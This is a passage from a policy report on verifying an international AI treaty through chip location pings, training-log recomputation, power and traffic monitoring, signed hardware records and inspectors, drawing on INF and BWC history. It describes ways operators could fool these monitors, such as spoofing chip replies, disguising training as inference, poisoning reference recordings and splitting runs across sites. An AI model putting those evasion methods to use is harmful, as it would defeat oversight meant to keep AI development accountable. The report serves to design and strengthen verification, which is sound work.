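Governments can also follow purchases. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks on buyers abroad, Feldgoise told Tavenner. These methods have led to criminal charges, yet hundreds of thousands of chips still got through. The bureau also has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

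### Rules against hiding

An AI agreement could adapt the INF Treaty's rules against interference and concealment by forbidding governments from disguising cooling equipment, falsifying electricity records or blocking the signals that locate chips. Governments would gather information about each other themselves, but the agreement would make that information harder to hide.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a treaty database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It contains ten rules against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all of them in bilateral treaties. Including such rules in an agreement among many countries would be new.

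Drafters of an AI agreement would have to define concealment carefully. The INF Treaty let crews keep missiles in their normal shelters, but everything inside a data centre is already out of sight. An operator may have good commercial reasons to enclose cooling equipment or generate its own electricity, and either would make its chips harder to count from outside.

### Chips that report their location

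Ping-based location verification could also help to show where a chip is. Trusted servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Singapore is about 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

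The measurement is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. A smuggler who copied a chip's secret identification key could leave another machine in Singapore to reply in its place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, and an inspector would have to find out why.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compared pings with satellite positioning, inventory software, and video, mail-in and physical inspections on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up on suspicious results, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It expects this approach to give investigators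 leads and raise smugglers' costs, but does not promise a complete count.

Accuracy would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty than for export controls. Pings locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but a treaty inspector would need to know whether it was in a declared data centre or an undeclared one across the same city.

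Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which combines data from servers with signal delays to locate chips, already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips by the count of 20.2 million. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It did not say when the requirement would begin.

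American law may soon go further under the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress and a sponsor of the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement in November supports his account.

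By 9 December 2026 the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to make rules for tracking or counting exported AI chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

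An earlier version, which a House committee passed in March, gave the department up to a year and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who can predict an audit can move chips before it starts. The INF Treaty's negotiators shared this concern, so they kept the chosen site secret until inspectors had arrived.

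The law would give the United States a one-sided advantage in monitoring, because it would help American officials track exported chips but give China no information about the chips in American data centres. It would also not cover the chips Huawei makes for use in China. To support a treaty, both countries would have to put their own chips under the same system and agree on who runs the servers. CSET suggests that a certified third party run them for export controls, and the joint secretariat in the example agreement could play a similar role.

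### Removing or destroying chips

Destroying chips would be even easier to verify than destroying missiles. Inspectors could check the serial numbers against the registry, test a sample to confirm that the chips worked, and watch a machine crush them. A government that did not want to lose expensive equipment could instead put the chips in a sealed store or move them to a data centre that inspectors monitor.

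Deciding which chips to destroy is difficult because no government wants to give up all its AI chips, which hospitals, banks and laboratories also use. The INF Treaty abolished two categories of missile, so the correct number after the eliminations was zero. An agreement on AI could require countries to remove chips above a national limit, or any found outside the registry. Inspectors would then need an accurate count of the chips that remained.

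New production could also quickly undo the effect of destroying chips. Emberson estimates that total computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If that continues, destroying half of all chips would set capacity back by only about seven months. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning production as well.

### Who would do the inspecting

Inspectors can work for the governments themselves, as they did under the INF Treaty, or for an international body such as the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at which arrangement governments had chosen, using their database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

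Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors for 95% of their verification mechanisms and on inspectors from international bodies for 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, international bodies supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms. These bodies also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of governments inspecting each other.

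These percentages come from small samples and are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Many of the bilateral mechanisms presumably come from successive American-Soviet agreements, whose negotiators copied from one another. The figures reliably show what governments have preferred, but not whether either kind of inspector is better at detecting cheating.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also have practical reasons to prefer an international body for an agreement with many members. Hundreds of bilateral arrangements would be hard to coordinate, and an accused government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The 9M729 case supports the second reason, since the United States made the accusation alone and NATO as a whole took more than four years to endorse it.

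One proposal would create a new organisation with a global monitoring network as its main source of information. The network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, which would avoid the problem that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused: governments are reluctant to accuse each other. Automatic inspections would also make false alarms more harmful, because each one could send inspectors into an innocent company.

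Staffing would be another problem. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the same account, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspections may need such engineers to judge unusual clusters or signs of tampering, but not to count servers or read serial numbers. Inspectors would also have to revise their procedures often, since AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

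For an agreement between only the United States and China, past practice suggests using American and Chinese inspectors. Each country would host inspections as well as conduct them, so its inspectors would have the same incentive for restraint as the teams at Votkinsk and Magna. But covered chips are also in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that would not be parties. Those governments might be more willing to admit an international team than one from either rival.

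## 2023–2026: Proposals for checking what AI chips compute

Inspectors could use a registry to learn how many chips a data centre has, but not what the chips are doing. A data centre can use the same chips for a forbidden training run or for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions). The Votkinsk plant posed a similar problem, because it lawfully made a missile that closely resembled a banned one.

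At Votkinsk, CargoScan could distinguish the two missiles by measuring one stage. A training run has no fixed dimension to measure, because its operator writes the software and can change how the chips behave. The weights, code and training data would be the best evidence, but they are a company's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Inspectors therefore need to check a company's claims about its training runs without seeing this material.

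*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task at known data centres into two parts. Inspectors must establish that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and that it accounts for everything the chips did.

### Snapshots of the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep evidence of what they have trained. The scheme relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Anyone with a file can recompute its hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or find another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give inspectors a hash while keeping the file secret, but cannot substitute a different file later.

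The scheme would work like this:

1. At random moments, on average every ten days, software built into the chip pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and computes a hash. The owner stores the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
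3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer takes the matching transcript to a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster repeats parts of the training to check that they produce the recorded weights.
5. Programs on the same cluster test whether the run obeyed the agreement, for instance by calculating its size, and report only the answer.

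Because the snapshots come at random times, an owner cannot swap in innocuous weights just before one. There are also so many weights that two different training runs would practically never produce the same ones, so a snapshot from one chip can reveal a run that used thousands of chips.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed. If their owner had 100,000 chips, examining about 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 a year, because the chips used for the run would be a smaller share of the total. Using fewer chips for longer would barely lower the odds of detection, since inspectors would have more chances to pick each one.

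Smaller runs take much more work to find. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the present worldwide count of 20.2 million chips, the same method would require about 470 inspectors.

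These figures apply to runs that reach twice the threshold, because snapshots from the first half of such a run show only a model of legal size. Inspectors would have to examine more chips to catch a run before it exceeds the threshold, because they would need to detect runs at a fraction of the limit.

The hardest unsolved problem is detecting a forged transcript, a false training history that ends in the recorded weights. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking such histories. Shavit suggested defences such as requiring every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. Developers could also submit hashes of their training data before they begin. This is harder with reinforcement learning, where the data may not exist until the model produces it.

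The scheme also needs chips with suitable security features, which many older ones lack. Some AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that produces no weights to record. Shavit proposed exempting part of each owner's stock for this reason, but inspectors could then verify only the rest.

### Recomputing a random sample

Engineers have since built and tested versions of the fourth step. The operator logs its work in segments, inspectors choose some at random, and a trusted cluster reruns them.

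In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the developer submits hashes of its intermediate weights before a random number determines which segments of the run the verifier will repeat. This order matters because a developer that knew the selection beforehand could do those segments honestly and invent the others. After each draw, the developer can delete the intermediate weights that the verifier did not request, which saves a great deal of storage.

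The sampling formula from Votkinsk also applies here. If 1% of the logged segments are false, 300 random recomputations have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

How much computation 1% of the records could hide depends on how many chips the log covers. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Falsifying records for 1% of that work could hide 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in the example agreement. To hide a full run of 10^26, the operator would have to falsify about 8% of the year's records, and 37 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If a government instead spread the run over 5 million chips,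 only 0.16% of the country's records would be false, and inspectors would need about 1,900 checks for the same chance.

Repeating such a sample takes relatively little compute. If a run of 10^26 operations consisted of 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them would take 0.3% of the run's compute, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform in about nine days.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a prototype to let researchers prove how they had trained a model. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, links the records in a signed chain so that nobody can remove one undetected, and occasionally repeats an update. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the prototype running, training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

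That overhead is modest, but the largest model in the test had only about 1/200 as many weights as Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. The practical version of the prototype also assumes that the developer cannot break into the disguised program that signs the records, which is probably true of a university laboratory but might not be true of an intelligence agency.

Honest recomputation does not always give identical results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was asked the same question 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers. The paper's own method checks inference by having a trusted copy of the model predict each token (a word or part of one) using the operator's random seed. More than 98% of the tokens match. The method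 can reliably detect the use of a cheaper, less precise version of the model within 300 tokens.

Checks on inference would matter for a treaty because the obvious way to hide training is to report it as inference. If inspectors can confirm that the chips produced the logged answers, the operator has less unexplained computing time for anything else.

Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing its inputs. These would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but they are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. The estimate comes from the paper on TOPLOC, another method of checking inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that repeating samples of the computation takes much less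 computing power but gives only statistical assurance.

### Work that nobody logged

Random recomputation can expose false records in the operator's log, but not work the operator never logged, because the sample is drawn only from the log. The 95% figure assumes that the log is complete and that the trusted cluster detects every false segment it recomputes.

Inspectors could look for work missing from the records by accounting for the chips' time. They would multiply the number of registered chips by the hours in the period, then subtract the chip-hours accounted for in verified records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre would then argue that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

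The share of chip time left unlogged would have to be small. Suppose a data centre's operator logs 80% of the time on its 100,000 H100s and says the chips were idle for the rest. The unlogged 20% equals 20,000 chips working full time, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 145 days.

An operator could also claim that a job took ten hours when eight would have been enough, and use the other two for secret training. Inspectors would need to calculate how quickly an efficient cluster could have finished the job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Sensors that measure the chips' activity could provide an independent check.

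### Measuring electricity use

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might show whether chips did more work than the operator declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a cheat could hide from one. The energy needed for an operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. It can do the declared work economically and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The meter therefore sets this limit:

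hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden one could use. Spare energy comes from running fans and other overheads more efficiently than the inspectors must allow for. Suppose declared operations use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy each and hidden ones use 0.5. Even without spare energy, 100 declared operations could conceal 40 hidden ones. The hidden work must also fit into the time the chip has free.

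In measurements on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of the work the chip could do at the declared precision. This limit can exceed 100% because hidden work can use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions.

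If the 5.9% figure also applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it would allow a run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days. A power meter is therefore useful mainly when combined with recomputation.

Other researchers have used finer measurements to identify the type of work a chip is doing. During training, a chip repeatedly processes some data and then updates the model's weights, and its power use dips briefly during each update. Inference doesn't update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables.

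Both teams trained software on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looked like on a particular chip and flagged anything different.

| Study | Hardware | Main result | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | About 43% accuracy against one disguise |
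| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detection of one disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | All 188 episodes of training hidden among inference found, typically within 3 seconds | No detection after the operator corrupted the reference recording |

The first two teams had the most trouble with a disguise that combined a large amount of inference with small updates to a few added weights. This disguise works better for adjusting an existing model than for training a new one. Disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so a hidden run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, giving inspectors more time to find it.

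The chip's own readings are the easiest to collect, but an operator who controls the software could falsify them. Kimpson and colleagues write that the secure equipment needed to prevent this does not yet exist. Inspectors can avoid the problem by using their own probe, provided they can protect it from tampering.

Kimpson's method is vulnerable in a different way, because inspectors have to make the reference recording on the operator's own chip. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level stopped the monitor from raising any alarm for one kind of hidden training. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so testing it that way would not have warned inspectors that it had failed. To prevent this, inspectors would need to control the chip's software while recording.

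False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses many chips at once. But nobody has shown how well this works in a full data centre, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights.

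### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, because each group of chips learns from different examples and must share the resulting changes to the weights. Chips running inference on text mostly take words in and send words out. Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this difference by having inspectors divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, leave the fast connections within each group, and replace those between groups with very slow ones. Visits and cameras would show whether anyone had changed the wiring.

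Their estimates for one group of 128 chips use figures from Llama 3.1:

| Type of traffic | Data per second in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training across groups | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods that save traffic | 13.1 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Inference on text, incoming | 85 kilobytes |

The second row shows the case where groups share changes 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Even then, the limit would slow a training run about a hundredfold but leave room for inference. Loading the model through the limited connection would take about 75 days, so operators would need a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours.

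This check needs no access to weights, code or data. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have it ready in less than two years. However, they present the numbers as an illustration. Better methods of splitting training across distant chips would require a lower limit, and images and video need more traffic than text. Operators might also hide radio links between groups, which inspectors could block by enclosing each group in a metal cage.

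A change in how developers train models could undermine the idea altogether. If a model learns mainly from text that it or another model has generated, most of the computation is inference, which separate groups can do within the limit. The example agreement would count that inference only if its definition of a training run included it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to restrict fast communication between chips. One permanently fixes which chips can communicate quickly, and the other sets an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can do so or on their total traffic. An adjustable cap would be easier to update, but also easier for a government to lift if it abandoned the agreement. Chips that could only do inference would be harder to convert to training. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*,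 existing inference chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined government might use them anyway.

Inspectors could also record traffic without limiting it. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Later, inspectors could choose some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would compare it with the declared work. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the device sent, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

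Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to prevent anyone from carrying the model out on a storage drive.

### Chips that sign records of their own use

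A chip could also report its own work. Some processors already have a protected area that keeps programs and data secret even from the machine's owner, and the H100 has a version of this. A treaty could use such features as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries an approved digital signature.
2. As it works, it records hashes of the programs and data it loads.
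3. It signs the record with a secret key stored inside the chip.
4. The joint secretariat uses the matching public key to confirm which chip signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.
5. A trusted cluster compares the record with the operator's declaration.

Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a valid signature does not prove that the chip recorded its work accurately. An operator who extracted the secret key could sign false records on another machine, and a manufacturer could build in a way to switch recording off. Under the example agreement, China would have to trust records from chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust records from chips designed by Huawei. Soviet officials had a similar worry about an American X-ray machine at Votkinsk and demanded test results before accepting it.

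The technology also does not yet meet the needs of a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the protected mode on current AI chips does not cover work spread over several chips, although Nvidia has suggested adding this in its next generation of chips. Attackers may also be able to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing.

A separate secure processor beside the chip might be quicker to introduce. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that could save copies of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, and disable the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. They estimate that engineers could design and test such a device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

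### Inspectors and evaluators inside companies

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, verification would depend more on people. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include repeating declared work. Inspectors could also watch an operator switch off chips whose work it could not explain.

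Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which requires new technology. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those who ordered it.

AI companies have started to admit outsiders voluntarily. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. For a separate review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

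Outside readers depend on what METR can publish. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report on the four companies noted otherwise.

METR's access went further in one respect than that of the American monitors at Votkinsk, who had to stay outside the plant. METR could study the models themselves and question a company that had built them, which no current probe can do. But its assessment of the four companies covered one month, while the monitors were at Votkinsk permanently. METR was also assessing the risks of AI agents, not accounting for every chip a company used.

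METR also had no treaty right to this access. In the CargoScan dispute, the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking an agreement. If one of the four companies had shut METR out, METR might have objected publicly or relied on a contract, but no government would have violated an agreement with another.

The company also chooses whom to invite and what to show them, whereas the INF Treaty let the rival government send its own inspectors. A company planning a forbidden run could decline to invite anyone, and a secret government laboratory would have no reason to volunteer. A company also cannot guarantee access if its own government forbids it. A treaty could require both governments to admit inspectors to every declared data centre, including government-run ones, even if a company objects.

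## 2023–2026: Where limits on AI face the problems of the biological weapons ban

Inspectors in an AI data centre would see lawful equipment and have to find out how its owner was using it, as British and American visitors did in Russian biological laboratories. Several other problems of the BWC recur in AI, some in a milder form.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared the BWC with four other arrangements, including the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention, to draw lessons for AI. They concluded that the BWC's lack of verification let the Soviet Union run Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people, until defectors exposed it. An AI agreement would therefore need strong verification, such as on-site inspections or continuous monitoring, and would also have to protect secrets and adapt quickly to new technology.

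The history only partly supports the main conclusion. American agencies were right about the Sverdlovsk outbreak within about a year, long before the first defector, although they underestimated the programme behind it. But they had no evidence that other governments could examine, and there was no body able to collect it. An AI agreement would need a way to prove breaches as well as detect them.

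Wasil and colleagues also wrongly describe the protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 as VEREX's proposal. The VEREX experts only assessed possible measures, and governments negotiated the protocol afterwards in the Ad Hoc Group. This matters for AI because a favourable technical study in 1993 did not lead to an agreement, and research showing that inspectors could verify a limit on AI may not lead to one either.

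### Permitted and prohibited work on the same equipment

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think dual use is a harder problem for AI than it was for some earlier treaties. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so chemical inspectors can check whether it is present. AI inspectors might have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous.

How often inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a training run depends on the rule. The example agreement between the United States and China forbids any undeclared run above the compute threshold, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would need to establish only the size of the run and whether the operator had declared it. That is much easier than judging intent, as the BWC requires, but it makes the agreement depend on a compute threshold that becomes less meaningful as training methods improve.

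### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, through better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute / r^t

Estimates of *r* differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the best guess at ten, with an 80% chance that it lies between two and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability halves every two months.

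The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. That rate mainly measures the compute needed to run a finished model, so it is an imperfect guide to training.

The table shows what these rates would mean for an ability that now takes a run of 10^26 operations, or 289 days on 10,000 H100s.

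| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Chips needed after two years, for a 289-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 months | 1,600 |
| 3 times | 25 months | 1,100 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 100 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3 |

The second row matches an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. The last row is hard to believe for more than a short period. Epoch AI explains that many such estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, and that some give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure ability, which can make progress look faster than it is.

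A cheat limited to small runs might gain less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move from an older design to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, which is still a thousandth of the example threshold.

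Even at the slowest of these rates, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Scher's draft treaty starts low, with a ban at 10^24 operations. It would also regulate any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of peak speed, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in six months. Each reduction in the limits would also bring more universities and small companies into the verification system, until inspectors faced something like the thousands of biological facilities that Mahley described in 2001.

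Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into better AI methods. Verifying such a restriction would resemble verifying compliance with the BWC, because research can take place in an ordinary office or a classified laboratory. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. A government might struggle to recruit researchers in secret because so few people can now advance the most capable models, but it would no longer need them if AI systems could do the research themselves.

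### Training at several sites

A large training run is easiest to find when all its chips are in one place. Methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, make it easier to spread the chips out. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging results with the others, so the sites need to communicate far less.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of two to five gigabits per second, which data centres can achieve over the existing internet. In tests, models trained with this method averaged 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

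Volunteers who pool their computers over the internet are much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest volunteer training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary runs. Volunteer runs were growing about 20-fold a year and ordinary runs fivefold, so at those rates the volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

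A government that already has the chips does not face this difficulty. The 50,000 missing chips in the earlier example would draw about 50 megawatts at one site. Split among eight sites, they would draw about six megawatts at each and be easier to pass off as ordinary computing. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which moving from one site to eight wasted the equivalent of a third of the training compute. With that loss, the secret run of 10^26 operations would take 87 days instead of 58. A monitoring system that needs 60 days could then catch the run before it ended, but only if it could detect the smaller sites.

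A company could also rent chips from several cloud providers so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Banks' experience suggests making the providers report to one authority that can add the pieces together. In the example agreement, the joint secretariat could do this if providers also had to report customers' smaller jobs.

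### Gains after the initial training

Developers can improve a model after pretraining by training it further with reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each problem. Most proposals barely cover the further training. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one gives a number for the compute used in training after pretraining.

Giving a trained model more compute to work on a task helps more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that extra compute improved performance on all seven benchmarks tested. The usual amounts left considerable room for improvement in difficult mathematics, expert-level academic questions and cyber tasks, but much less in health questions and software engineering. A treaty therefore could not use one fixed rate to convert between compute spent in training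 and compute spent afterwards. An inspector who tested a model with the usual amount of compute might also underestimate what its owner could make it do.

Barnett considers the possibility that only enormous amounts of computation would make an otherwise safe model dangerous. The operator might then need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

### Copies of the weights and company secrets

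A finished model is easier to hide than the equipment that trained it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved versions of the model, and no one has found a way to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

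Likewise, someone who keeps a single vial of a germ culture can grow more. INF inspectors, by contrast, could watch a crew cut up a missile and count one fewer. An AI agreement would therefore gain much more from stopping a forbidden training run before it finished than from ordering the owner to delete the model afterwards.

Weights are also as valuable to an AI company as a bacterial strain is to a drug company, and the drug industry's objections helped to defeat the BWC protocol. An inspector who takes a sample of bacteria gets the strain itself, but hashes and trusted clusters could let inspectors check a training run without seeing the weights. If engineers can make these methods secure, AI companies would have less reason to fear inspections than drug manufacturers did. Military data centres would remain a problem, because a government might refuse to admit foreign inspectors at all.

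### Where AI is easier to monitor than biology

A biological weapons programme has no bottleneck comparable to AI's need for specialised chips and electricity, because many dangerous germs occur in nature and ordinary companies use the equipment needed to grow them. Barnett thinks chip production is unlikely to spread beyond a few large factories soon, because new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Most computing capacity is also in relatively few large data centres.

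*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect the largest training runs if training keeps spreading across sites. However, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* expects developers to build single data centres that use several gigawatts before they divide runs among distant ones. The largest runs may therefore stay visible into the 2030s.

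Any particular ability would become hard to monitor much sooner. If the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year, an ability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 100 in five years. If it fell tenfold a year, that drop would take only two years. Chip counts and power use might therefore provide good evidence for only a few years under an agreement meant to keep countries from developing a specific dangerous ability.

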